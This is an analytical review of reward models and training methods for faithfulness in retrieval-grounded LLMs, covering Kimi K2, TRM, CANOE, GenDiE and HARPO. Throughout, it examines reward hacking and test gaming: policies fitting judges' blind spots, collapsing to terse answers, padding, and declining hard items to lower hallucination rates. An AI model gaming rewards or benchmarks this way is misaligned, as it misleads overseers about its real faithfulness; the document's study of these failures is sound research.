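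For open-ended requests, K2 judges its own answers by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. One rubric calls for succinct answers that fully address the user's intent, which should discourage evasive answers. Other rubrics forbid opening with praise for the question or explaining why the answer is good.

The team admits that these rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the matter is ambiguous. The rubrics penalize disclaimers and hedges such as "this may not be accurate", so K2 "may occasionally overstate certainty".

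This could conflict with the faithfulness reward. If the resident asks when the footbridge will reopen, a careful reply is "probably in July or August, if the repairs start on time". The rubrics discourage "probably", but a strict faithfulness judge is more likely to reject the claim without it. The policy can avoid both penalties by leaving out the months. The rubrics might also discourage justified abstentions, if K2 treats "the notice doesn't name the designer" as a hedge. The Kimi Team doesn't say whether the rubrics apply to answers that the faithfulness judge also scores.

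K2's training algorithm might make it less sensitive to the judge's mistakes than GRPO would. For each answer, it minimizes

(r − r̄ − τ · log(new probability ÷ old probability))²,

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward of the group, and τ limits how far the policy moves. The expression is zero when the logarithm equals (r − r̄)/τ. Unlike GRPO, K2's algorithm doesn't divide r − r̄ by the group's standard deviation, so small differences in reward have only a small effect. A false alarm about one sentence in a long answer therefore does little harm, provided the reward gives partial credit. If the reward is all-or-nothing, the false alarm still costs the whole point.

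### K2's scores

The Kimi Team compared K2 with other companies' models on three tests of faithfulness. None of the models used extended reasoning.

| Model | FACTS Grounding score | Hallucination rate, HHEM | Hallucination rate, FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 88.5 | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.6 | 5.5% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.2 | 3.3% | 9.0% |
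| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 68.5 | 5.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 68.3 | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The three original judges that produce the FACTS scores would pass about 89% of answers from a model that was always grounded, and K2 scored 88.5. K2 may have been grounded nearly every time, or it may have learned to write in a way that these judges seldom reject.

Training on a similar judge makes the second explanation more plausible. The FACTS judges miss many ungrounded answers. If Moonshot's judge tends to miss the same errors, training would leave them in K2's answers and the benchmark would not detect them. If both kinds of judge also reject careful inferences, K2 would score higher by avoiding inferences. A high FACTS score is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness for K2 than for a model that never trained on such a judge.

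K2 also does well on the other two tests, which use different methods. Its lead over GPT-4.1, Qwen and DeepSeek is smaller on FaithJudge than on FACTS, and Gemini, which trails K2 on FACTS, scores higher on FaithJudge. We would expect this if training had fitted K2 to FACTS in particular. But the pattern is only suggestive, because K2's lead over Claude grows from 4.9 points to 9.6 and the two tests use different tasks and scales.

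None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the judge. DeepSeek-V3 is the closest to a control because its architecture is similar to K2's, but the two models differ in size, training data and almost every later stage of training. K2's 20-point lead on FACTS could come from any of these differences.

Other results in the same report give a little evidence on whether K2 simply says less. A model that had learned to withhold information might do badly on questions whose answers are in the supplied text. K2 scored 93.5 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the highest score in the table. It scored 77.1 on FRAMES, which requires reasoning over long texts, slightly behind DeepSeek's 79.2. Its 49.1 on LongBench v2, another long-text test, was the lowest of five scores. K2 can evidently find facts in a source, though it is not unusually good at this in long ones. The questions in these tests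 have definite answers, so the scores don't show how much K2 leaves out of a summary.

### HHEM and the answer rate

HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, is a classifier from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software. It gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In the original test, a model must summarize 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and Daily Mail articles, using only the facts in them.

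Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* also gives each model's *answer rate*, the share of documents that it agreed to summarize, and the average length of its summaries. These are the August 2025 figures for K2 and four of its rivals, with Moonshot's own results for comparison:

| Model | Hallucination rate, Moonshot's test | Hallucination rate, Vectara's leaderboard | Answer rate | Words per summary |
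|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 89.5% | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview versions) | 2.2% | 1.3% | 91.2% | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 100% | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 100% | 116 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 11.1% | 8.0% | 100% | 79 |

All four rivals had lower hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard than in Moonshot's test, while K2's rate was the same in both. Moonshot used the open version of HHEM and Vectara the commercial one, which could explain why the rivals' rates differ. K2's rate may have stayed the same by chance, since it corresponds to only about nine flagged summaries. K2's lead over Gemini was 1.1 points in Moonshot's test and 0.2 on the leaderboard, although the two used slightly different previews of Gemini.

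K2 declined to summarize about one document in ten, more than any other model on the leaderboard except Qwen2.5-Max. Vectara reports that certain words in harmless articles triggered some models' content filters, so the faithfulness reward may not be the cause of K2's refusals.

The refusals also don't explain K2's low hallucination rate. Vectara calculated the rates from the 831 documents that every model summarized, so refusing hard documents couldn't improve K2's position. If K2 had summarized the documents it refused and hallucinated in a tenth of those summaries, its rate over all 1,000 documents would still be about 2%, the same as GPT-4.1's.

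Length explains part of K2's lead over Claude but little of its lead over GPT-4.1 and Gemini, which wrote summaries about as long as K2's. If Claude's errors were spread evenly over its words, cutting its summaries to 73 words would lower its error rate from 4.5% to about 2.9%, closing a little less than half of the gap with K2. Copying is harder to rule out as an explanation, because neither Moonshot nor Vectara measured it.

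By late 2025 the best models had similar scores on this leaderboard, and Vectara replaced the test with a harder one. The new test has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, including legal, medical and technical texts. The prompt forbids inference, limits the summary to 20% of the article's length, and includes a sentence the model can use to decline if the text is unreadable or insufficient. Hallucination rates rose sharply. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both hallucinated in more than 10% of their summaries, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 13.6%.

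CodingFleet, a website that reproduced some of the new results in May 2026, lists a later Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, at 10.8%. This is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro (10.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10.6%), and well behind GPT-5.4 Mini (5.5%). K2.6's position is less impressive than that of Kimi K2, which was near the top of the old leaderboard at 1.1%. The higher figure doesn't mean that Moonshot's models got worse, because the articles and the prompt changed as well as the model. K2.6 is also no longer Moonshot's newest model, since SemiAnalysis dates the launch of Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026.

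CodingFleet gives K2.6's answer rate only as 95% or more. The exact figure matters more on the new leaderboard, because Vectara now calculates each model's hallucination rate from only the articles that model summarized. A model's rate therefore falls if it declines articles it would have gotten wrong, as Vectara points out. If K2.6 declined 5% of the articles and would have hallucinated in all of those summaries, its rate over the full set would be 15.3%.

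### FaithJudge

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* presents FaithJudge, also from Vectara, as a response to the limits of existing detectors. People first mark the hallucinations in several models' answers to a task. A general language model then judges a new model's answer to the same task, with the marked answers in the prompt as examples. The tasks are summarizing, answering questions from retrieved text, and describing structured data in words.

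If annotators had already marked "galvanised steel" as unsupported in other models' replies about the footbridge, a judge given those examples would be more likely to flag the same invention in a new reply. The examples may help less when a new model makes a mistake the earlier models didn't, such as inventing a reopening ceremony.

Moonshot used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. It reports 6.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, close to the 6.26% in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). For GPT-4.1, Moonshot reports 9.0% and the poster reports 11.94%. Since the two sources can differ by about three points on the same model, the 0.6-point gap between K2 and Gemini is very weak evidence that the two models differ.

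### How TRM judges a sentence

Moonshot rewarded sentences for having support. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that this can make a model trust its documents too much. In their opening example, a document gives 1949 as the publication year of George Orwell's *1984*, and a model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949, although he wrote it in 1948. Ma and colleagues blame overreliance on the source, but "published in 1949" doesn't entail "written in 1949", so a strict faithfulness verifier would also reject this answer.

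A case from their data supports the argument better. A user asks what a seller owes for refusing to deliver goods. One retrieved document states that the E-Commerce Law requires compensation of three to ten times the price, and the answer repeats this. According to the annotator, the law has no such rule. The sentence is faithful to the document but wrong, so a reward for faithfulness alone would encourage it.

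TRM, which stands for Thinking-supervised Reward Model, judges each sentence of an answer in a fixed order:

1. It decides whether the sentence is faithful to the documents (1) or not (0). Reasonable inferences count as faithful, and so do sentences with no real content.
2. It writes a short explanation that starts from this verdict and brings in the model's own knowledge.
3. It decides whether the sentence is correct (1) or not (0).

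The compensation sentence gets 1 for faithfulness and 0 for correctness. Another answer puts 100 grams of ham sausage at about 212 kilocalories, a figure that isn't in any of the documents. TRM gives it 0 for faithfulness and 1 for correctness, because the figure agrees with common knowledge.

Only the correctness score goes into the policy's reward. This may suit a search engine, whose documents are often unreliable, but it is a poor fit for grounded generation. In the footbridge reply, TRM would have to judge from general knowledge whether the engineers will use galvanised steel. Under its prompt, an unsupported sentence is incorrect only if the claim "cannot be reasonably inferred from context or common sense". Replacing corroded cables with galvanised ones sounds reasonable, so the invented detail could easily earn the reward.

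### Training and testing the judge

Ma and colleagues collected 2,133 queries from Tencent's search engine, with 8,648 answers containing 93,322 sentences. One annotator labelled each sentence faithful or unfaithful. A second annotator saw this label, checked the facts using web searches and reference works, then judged whether the sentence was correct and gave a brief reason. About 87% of the sentences were correct.

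They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to reproduce the two labels and the reason, then trained it with GRPO, weighting the correctness verdict twice as heavily as the faithfulness verdict. Unlike the second annotator, TRM can't search the web, so when the documents are wrong or don't cover a claim, it has to rely on what it learned in training.

The table compares TRM with simpler reward models on 9,254 test sentences. The last column shows how often each model identified the worst candidate answer to a query, usually out of four.

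| Reward model | F1 on incorrect sentences | Found the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Correctness of each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Faithfulness, then correctness | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| TRM (faithfulness, reasoning, correctness) | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| TRM after reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Judging sentences instead of whole answers brought most of the improvement in F1. The faithfulness verdict alone added almost nothing, and the written reasoning added a little more. The test has only 214 queries, and the final version of TRM found the worst answer in about five more of them than the model that judges only correctness.

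All of these scores are low. Flagging every sentence as incorrect would give an F1 of 0.22. The published scores imply that the final TRM flagged about 30% of the incorrect sentences, and that about 41% of its flags were right. Its overall accuracy was about 86%, lower than the 88% that a judge would get by approving every sentence.

As a reward, TRM would therefore pass about 94% of correct sentences and 70% of incorrect ones, if its error rates stayed the same on the policy's answers. This 24-point gap is much narrower than HalluGuard's 68-point gap, although the tasks differ, and HalluGuard's doesn't include judging whether a source is true.

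Reinforcement learning improved TRM only after Ma and colleagues adjusted the reward. When they rewarded only correctness verdicts, the model became worse at finding the worst answer and had a lower F1 than after fine-tuning. Adding the faithfulness verdict to the reward helped it find the worst answer but still lowered its F1. Both measures improved only when the model also received a larger reward for catching an incorrect sentence and a larger penalty for missing one. This is probably because 87% of sentences are correct, so a model can score well by approving almost everything.

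### Training a policy with TRM

Ma and colleagues recognized that a short answer can be entirely correct and still not useful. They therefore added a second reward from a preference model, which compares the policy's whole answer with an existing answer in which TRM found no errors. Each sentence then earns

TRM's correctness score + β × (preference score for the whole answer),

and the preference score counts twice as much as TRM's. Suppose the preference score is +1 for a better answer and −1 for a worse one. A correct sentence then earns 3 in a preferred answer and −1 in a rejected one, while an incorrect sentence earns 2 or −2. An incorrect sentence in a preferred answer thus earns more than a correct one in a rejected answer. This protects against evasive answers and refusals, but it also means that a mistake costs the policy little if the answer as a whole is appealing.

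They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with each reward separately and with both together. One set of experiments used new Tencent queries and tested on 94 hard ones. The other used CRUD, a public Chinese dataset, and tested on 100 questions. GPT-4.1 judged every sentence for correctness. For the Tencent questions, it also received several wrong answers with the mistakes pointed out, much as FaithJudge does. To measure usefulness, GPT-4.1 compared each answer with the starting model's answer twice, once in each order, and an answer won only if GPT-4.1 preferred it both times.

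| Reward | Tencent: fully correct answers | Tencent: correct sentences | Tencent: usefulness, wins–losses | CRUD: fully correct answers | CRUD: correct sentences | CRUD: usefulness, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48 of 94 | 88.8% | – | 66 of 100 | 90.8% | – |
| Preference only | 53 | 86.7% | 34–28 | 76 | 91.8% | 76–6 |
| TRM only | 50 | 88.8% | 33–27 | 84 | 89.5% | 79–7 |
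| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 43–20 | 86 | 94.9% | 85–3 |

The combined reward did best on every measure. On CRUD, the rise from 66 to 86 fully correct answers is too large to be due to chance, but much of it would have happened without TRM, since the preference reward alone reached 76. On the Tencent queries, the combined reward beat the preference reward by only six answers. TRM probably helps, since adding it improved results on both datasets, but the test sets are small.

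Used alone, TRM raised the number of fully correct answers on CRUD from 66 to 84, but the share of correct sentences fell slightly because the flawed answers were much worse. On average, 66% of the sentences were wrong in the TRM-trained policy's 16 flawed answers, compared with 27% in the starting model's 34.

Shorter answers would produce this pattern, because a one-sentence answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Ma and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so this explanation is a guess. The answers can't have become useless, since GPT-4.1 preferred them to the starting model's by 79 to 7. But GPT-4.1 was also told to mark down redundant information, which favours concise answers. The Tencent results show no similar pattern.

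Ma and colleagues also didn't measure the faithfulness of the trained policy's answers or count refusals. The policy may have learned to correct errors in its documents, or to add plausible facts from memory that GPT-4.1 accepted. They didn't train a policy on a faithfulness reward for comparison either, so their claim that such rewards make models too trusting is untested in their setting. TRM already gives every sentence a faithfulness score, so they could have tested the claim by replacing the correctness score with that score in the same reward.

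## CANOE and GenDiE: training for faithfulness without a separate reward model

Moonshot and Tencent each trained a separate judge to supply rewards, but two other systems from 2025, CANOE and GenDiE, don't use one. CANOE trains a model on questions with known answers, so a simple program can check the replies. In GenDiE, the model that writes an answer also scores each of its sentences.

### Questions with known answers

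In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built CANOE's training data from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each fact links two things. For example, "country of origin" links Super Mario to Japan. GPT-4o writes a question about the first thing and a passage of about 150 words that is supposed to mention the fact. The correct answer is the second thing, "Japan", so a program only has to compare the model's reply with that word.

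The 10,000 questions are of four kinds:

- *Straightforward* (2,000): the passage states the answer.
- *Reasoning-required* (2,000): the model has to connect two to four facts.
- *Inconsistent* (1,000): the model gets up to three passages about different facts, in random order, and has to find the relevant one.
- *Counterfactual* (5,000): the researchers replace the answer with a similar but wrong one before GPT-4o writes the passage. If the passage says Super Mario comes from South Korea, the correct answer is "South Korea".

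The counterfactual questions are important because a model could answer many of the others from memory, without reading the passage.

Rule-based checking has drawbacks too. It only suits questions with very short answers, and it rejects correct answers that are worded differently, such as "Republic of Korea". Si and colleagues also don't describe checking whether GPT-4o's passages contain the facts. If a passage left out a fact, the reward would favour a lucky guess over a justified abstention.

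### How a short answer tests a long one

Si and colleagues first tried rewarding only the short answers, which made the long ones much worse. Asked to summarize an article, the trained model replied "Comedy clubs". Asked for the type and definition of a dance, it replied "Ballet". GPT-4o's average rating of its long answers fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5. The model had learned that a few words earn the full reward, and it kept answering that way when the task called for a paragraph. Such replies contain almost nothing for a verifier to reject, so the researchers treated their faithfulness score as meaningless and left it out.

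Their solution, Dual-GRPO, adds a test of the long answer:

1. The policy reads the passage and the question, then writes out its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences, and a short answer of a few words.
2. A program gives 1 point if the short answer exactly matches the known one (the *accuracy reward*).
3. The policy gets the same question again, but with its own long answer in place of the passage. If it now gives the correct short answer, the long answer earns 1 point (the *proxy reward*).
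4. Correct formatting earns 1 point.
5. GRPO compares the totals of seven replies to the same question and updates the policy.

Suppose the question is which crossing cyclists should use while the Harbour Street footbridge is closed, and the known answer is "Mill Lane". Correctly formatted replies would usually score as follows:

| Long answer | Short answer | Accuracy | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
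| "Cyclists should use the Mill Lane crossing." | Mill Lane | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus "Engineers will replace the cables with galvanised steel." | Mill Lane | 1 | 1 |
| The whole notice, copied out | Mill Lane | 1 | 1 |
| "Cyclists should use another crossing." | Mill Lane | 1 | 0 |
| "The notice doesn't name a crossing." | None | 0 | 0 |

The proxy reward penalizes the evasive answer, which most verifiers would pass, but it doesn't penalize the invented steel or the copying. A long answer only has to lead a reader to the right name, so the rest of it can contain anything that doesn't prevent that.

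The reader in step 3 is also the policy, which may have memorized the answer. Given "Super Mario comes from an Asian country", it could still output "Japan", so a vague answer would earn the point. Counterfactual questions make it harder for vague answers to earn the point, because the memorized answer is then wrong.

Any improvement in the unchecked sentences must come from generalization. A model that learns to take the main answer from the passage, even when the passage contradicts what it learned earlier, may start taking other details from the passage too. The ablation doesn't establish that the proxy reward causes this, because the model trained on short answers alone also had a different prompt, which asked only for a concise answer. Perhaps asking for a long answer as well would have been enough to prevent the collapse.

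### What CANOE improved

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows the results for Llama. It gives the percentage of replies that contain the right answer for the short tasks, and the percentage of answers in which MiniCheck found no unsupported statement for the long tasks.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | With CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (counterfactual passages) | 58.2 | 80.9 | 42.7 |
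| CNQ (counterfactual passages) | 45.2 | 73.4 | 55.9 |
| FaithEval (counterfactual, multiple choice) | 52.0 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| FiQA (true passages) | 59.3 | 84.9 | 79.6 |
| FollowRAG (retrieved passages) | 44.8 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| XSum (summaries) | 64.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| WikiLarge (simplified text) | 77.1 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| CLAPNQ (long answers) | 58.5 | 64.9 | 70.3 |

CANOE averages 73.6 and GPT-4o averages 65.3, but GPT-4o did better on all three long tasks and on retrieved passages. CANOE's lead comes mostly from passages that contradict common knowledge, which also make up half of its training data. ConFiQA and FiQA are especially similar to that data because CANOE uses the 41 Wikidata relations that ConFiQA's creators selected.

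Si and colleagues emphasize the larger of two average gains, 22.6 points rather than 16.2. That figure comes from counting a short answer as correct only if it matches exactly, so part of the gain comes from giving briefer answers. On FiQA, Llama before this training included the right answer 59.3% of the time but matched it exactly only 11.4% of the time.

The gains on long answers are smaller but more relevant here. On average, the share of answers with an unsupported statement fell from 33% to 25%. MiniCheck took no part in the training, so the policy couldn't have learned to exploit its mistakes. Shorter answers would also pass more often, though, and the paper doesn't report lengths. CANOE's summary of the article about comedy clubs has well over 100 words, so the model hadn't just learned to be terse. The researchers also tried a reward for length, to stop the policy from copying the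 passage into its long answer. They found no significant difference in task performance but don't report how much the model copied.

The average quality rating that GPT-4o gave rose from 64.3 to 79.7. GPT-4o's instructions mention readability and coherence but not completeness, so it could still give a high rating to a fluent summary that missed the main point.

Replacing the counterfactual questions with factual ones lowered the average faithfulness of long answers from 74.6 to 69.7. Replacing the reasoning-required questions with straightforward ones lowered it to 71.7, and doing the same with the inconsistent questions lowered it to 70.2. The training method mattered more than the mix of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples slightly lowered the average accuracy and cut the FollowRAG score from 44.8 to 21.0.

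To check general ability, Si and colleagues gave the models FaithEval's questions without any passage and found that CANOE could still recall common facts. They didn't test mathematics, coding or ordinary conversation.

### How GenDiE writes and scores sentences

*Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) uses the model's own probabilities to measure faithfulness. A sentence's score is the average log probability of its tokens, given the question, the passages and the preceding sentences. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.84, the score is about −0.17, compared with 0 for a perfectly predictable sentence.

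Training uses pairs of sentences that could continue the same answer, a target a and a worse alternative a′. Let P be the probability that corresponds to a sentence's score (0.84 in the example). Training maximizes

log P(a) + 0.5 · log(r ÷ (1 + r)),

where r is the odds of the target, P(a) ÷ (1 − P(a)), divided by the odds of the alternative. The first term teaches the model to write the target, and the second teaches it to score the target above the alternative. If P is 0.8 for the target and 0.7 for the alternative, r is 1.7 and the second logarithm is −0.46. Lowering the alternative to 0.5 raises r to 4 and the logarithm to −0.22.

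In the first round, the targets are sentences from the human-written answers in ASQA, the dataset of ambiguous questions that Wu and colleagues used. The model writes the alternatives without seeing the passages. Some alternatives may be right anyway, so Li and colleagues keep one only if the passages increase its predictability by a smaller proportion than they increase the target's.

In later rounds, the model writes both sentences in each pair. It samples three first sentences, then three continuations of each, and so on, building a tree of answers. A program picks the complete answer that best matches the reference answers. Each sentence in that answer forms a pair with an alternative from the same branching point, but only if the model scores the chosen sentence higher.

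The model can use the same scores when it answers a user. It keeps the three best partial answers, writes three candidates for the next sentence of each, and again keeps the three extended answers with the highest average score. The table shows the effects of this search and of training separately. *Greedy* decoding always takes the most likely next token, while *beam search* keeps several partial answers token by token. The base model is Llama-3.1-8B, and ConFiQA was not used in its training.

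| Model and decoding | ASQA: AlignScore (faithfulness) | ASQA: required answers found | ConFiQA: right answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, greedy | 65.3 | 41.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, beam search | 73.9 | 44.6 | 59.7 |
| GenDiE, greedy | 73.9 | 43.6 | 73.7 |
| GenDiE, beam search | 82.3 | 43.7 | 81.0 |
| GenDiE, sentence search | 84.9 | 45.8 | 84.6 |

GenDiE's training raised faithfulness on ASQA by more than 8 points with either ordinary decoding method, while the share of required answers it included hardly changed. The model therefore didn't become more faithful by leaving out what the question asked for, though it may have left out other details. When asked when Apple made the first iPhone, GenDiE wrote 33 words, taken almost entirely from the passages. A version trained on whole answers wrote 57, including unsupported praise for the phone's "sleek and stylish"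 design. Li and colleagues don't report average answer lengths or measure copying.

### Can a model score itself?

A sentence can have a high probability even if the passage doesn't support it. Suppose a sentence about the footbridge has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.9 and one, the wrong number of weeks, with 0.2. The sentence scores −0.26. A faithful paraphrase whose tokens all have a probability of 0.75 scores −0.29, so the sentence with the error would score higher.

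A longer version of *Generate Discriminate Evolve* illustrates the problem with a worked example that asks where in Montreal the Rogers Cup, a tennis tournament, takes place. Two partial answers differ only in whether they put the women's event at the IGA Stadium or the Aviva Centre, and they score −0.167 and −0.171. Such a small difference is weak evidence for either venue. Adding a predictable description of the stadium raises the best partial answer's score from −0.176 to −0.155, so padding can raise the average.

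GenDiE has some protection against rewarding its own errors. People wrote the first targets, and in later rounds the reference answers determine which complete answer the model learns from. The model's own score can only discard pairs of a target and an alternative. But the reference answers are short, much like CANOE's, so an answer that gives the right date and adds an invented detail can still become a target. And if the model scores an unfaithful alternative above a faithful target, GenDiE discards the pair, so training never corrects the mistake.

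Li and colleagues tested the self-scoring by replacing it for one round with the 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier from Honovich and colleagues. On ASQA, AlignScore was 73.8 with the classifier and 73.1 with self-scoring. Self-scoring found slightly more of the required answers (43.6% against 42.3%). This is encouraging, but both versions used the reference answers to choose complete answers, and that step may account for most of the performance. A version that kept every pair, whatever its score, would have shown how much the scores contribute. Li and colleagues also didn't compare the model's scores with human judgments of individual sentences.

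Errors could also accumulate over several rounds. The longer version gives AlignScore after each one, with greedy decoding:

| Training targets | ASQA, rounds 1 to 3 | ConFiQA, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GenDiE's own sentences after round 1 | 70.2, 73.1, 73.9 | 68.8, 71.2, 72.3 |
| Human-written sentences in every round | 70.2, 72.1, 71.7 | 68.8, 65.3, 64.7 |
| Whole answers instead of sentences | 65.5, 64.3, 64.5 | 68.1, 69.7, 69.8 |

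Faithfulness kept rising as measured by an outside verifier, so the model wasn't just growing more confident in its mistakes. But the gains were shrinking by the third round, and three rounds are too few to rule out a later decline.

### Compared with a trained verifier

Avoiding a verifier saves little money if the alternative is a small one like MiniCheck. CANOE's training involves 140,000 replies (10,000 questions, seven replies each, two passes). If each reply contained ten claims, checking them all would cost about $26 with MiniCheck, at the prices in its paper, and about $11,500 with GPT-4. CANOE instead has to generate a second answer for every reply. GenDiE also needs extra computation after training, because its sentence search can require 48 candidate sentences for a six-sentence answer.

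The stronger argument for both systems is that the policy has no separate judge whose mistakes it can exploit. CANOE's rule checks the short answer more reliably than a judge does, but it leaves most of the long answer unchecked. HalluGuard passed 22% of unsupported claims, whereas CANOE's reward passes every unsupported claim that doesn't change the short answer. CANOE's reward doesn't check the reasoning either, and Pham and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer made a small model's reasoning less faithful.

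Other papers have tried different substitutes for a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) uses the probability that a model replies "yes" when asked whether the context supports an answer. This needs no specially trained verifier, but it makes the reward depend on a judge again. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) computes its reward from likelihoods, as GenDiE does with its scores, and tests it partly on passages with placeholders that keep the model from relying on memory.

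In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) produced unfaithful examples by switching off the parts of a model that copy information from its source. They then trained Llama-2-7B to tell faithful answers from unfaithful ones. Its answers' average MiniCheck faithfulness score over five datasets was 82.4, compared with 73.0 after ordinary fine-tuning, and about the same as GPT-4o's. But on ELI5-WebGPT, whose questions need long explanations, the answers covered only 42.1% of the reference claims, compared with 47.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 59.0% for GPT-4o. At least on that dataset, the answers may have been more faithful partly because they contained less information.

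### Unanswerable questions

Neither CANOE nor GenDiE teaches a model when to abstain. Every CANOE question is supposed to have an answer in its passage, so a refusal earns neither the accuracy reward nor the proxy reward. GenDiE's training data leaves out 939 of ASQA's 4,353 training questions because the retrieved passages contained none of the reference answers. Neither paper reports how often its model refuses. FaithEval includes a set of unanswerable questions, but the CANOE paper uses only the counterfactual ones.

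One of their examples, a question about what Greeks say when they break plates, suggests that this could be a problem. The untrained Qwen model replies that the passages don't mention it, which the researchers mark as wrong. CANOE cites a sitcom character who shouts "Opa!" after breaking plates, infers that Greeks might say this too, and adds that the word often expresses joy or approval. The researchers mark all of it as correct. The guess about Greek custom is reasonable, but the sitcom episode doesn't entail it, and a strict verifier might well score the abstention higher.

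*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) introduces a benchmark that could measure this directly. It pairs each question with two contexts, only one of which contains enough information to answer it. A model has to answer when given that context and abstain when given the other, so it can't succeed by always answering or always abstaining.

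## HARPO and BALTO: rewards for the exact words that lack support

Most of the training methods described so far give each answer a single score, which GRPO applies to every token in it. Suppose a long reply about the Harbour Street footbridge is correct except for "six weeks". If the reply scores below its group's average, training makes the correct statements about the corrosion and the budget less likely, along with "six". This is called the credit-assignment problem.

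*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an answer lacks support when Qwen3-8B answers financial questions from supplied documents. On average, 2.77% of an answer's tokens were unsupported, yet 94.7% of the groups of eight answers contained at least one flawed answer. At a rate of 2.77%, a 300-token answer has about eight unsupported tokens, and a penalty on the whole answer also falls on the other 292.

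Some of this cancels out over many samples. The corrosion sentence also appears in good replies, where training makes it more likely, so a single score mainly makes learning slower and noisier. But the penalty on optional details doesn't cancel out, because they appear mostly in longer replies, which fail more often. The policy therefore learns to omit these details even when the source supports them.

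### HARPO's reward

Yu and colleagues at Huawei published HARPO in October 2026. It uses a reward model called HA-GRM to mark the unsupported spans in an answer. The faithfulness reward is the share-of-text penalty from the first section. An answer with no marked spans gets 1, and any other answer gets minus the fraction of its text that is marked. Only answers with no marked spans also earn a writing reward, for which HA-GRM compares them with a reference answer on helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and novelty.

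| Answer | Faithfulness reward | Eligible for the writing reward? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 characters, 40 of them flagged | −0.10 | No |
| The same, with 20 of the flagged characters deleted | −0.05 | No |
| The same, with all 40 deleted | 1 | Yes |
| The original, plus 400 characters of supported padding | −0.05 | No |
| A refusal | 1 | Yes |

Deleting half of the flagged text gains 0.05, and deleting the other half gains another 1.05, so the reward is nearly all-or-nothing. The flagged share matters mainly when every answer in a group has a flag. GRPO then magnifies the small differences when it divides by the spread, and padding an answer raises its reward as much as deleting half of its fabrications.

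HARPO doesn't solve the credit problem either. It finds the faulty words but uses them only to calculate one number, which GRPO applies to every token.

The faithfulness reward gives a refusal the same 1 as a perfect answer, so the writing reward has to separate them. A refusal should lose the comparison with a good reference answer, but the paper doesn't specify how a loss changes the total reward. If a win adds 1 and a loss adds nothing, a group with one good answer (2 points), one refusal (1 point) and two flawed answers (−0.1 each) averages 0.7. The refusal scores above that average, so training still makes it more likely.

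Little else discourages refusing. The KL penalty only weakly discourages refusals, as calculated in the first section. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy writes, so it has few refusals to reinforce if the starting model almost never refuses. This protection comes from the starting model rather than the reward.

### The detector

HA-GRM is Qwen3-4B trained on the summaries and question answers in RAGTruth, with their human-marked spans. For each answer it examines, it receives 1 point for correct formatting. If its verdict on the whole answer is right, it also receives the span-F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the characters it marked match those the annotators marked.

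This reward may make the detector too lenient. Span-F1 is undefined when the detector correctly marks nothing in a faithful answer. *SOPO* (2026), which trains a similar detector, counts this case as 1. If HARPO does too, correctly approving an answer would earn 2 points, while correctly flagging one would earn only about 1.5, because HA-GRM's span-F1 is about 0.5 even after training. The detector would then maximize its reward by flagging an answer only when it estimates at least a two-thirds chance that the answer is unfaithful. The results fit this explanation, since the full HA-GRM has higher precision (85.9% against 82.7%) and slightly lower recall (71.6% against 72.7%) than a version rewarded only for its verdicts.

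These are the results for whole answers on the RAGTruth test set:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | about 69 | 80.67 | 74.58 |
| Qwen3-4B after supervised training | 81.04 | 56.20 | 66.37 |
| HA-GRM | 85.88 | 71.58 | 78.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.54 | 93.20 | 70.39 |
| GPT-4o | 55.67 | 92.95 | 69.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.83 | 91.21 | 68.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.97 | 98.71 | 61.79 |

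(Qwen3-4B's precision follows from its recall and F1.)

Supervised training did worse overall because of the business descriptions, which neither version was trained on. On these, its F1 fell from 85.4 to 65.1, while HA-GRM scored 83.9. On question answering, which both were trained on, the supervised version scored 70.5, higher than HA-GRM's 67.8.

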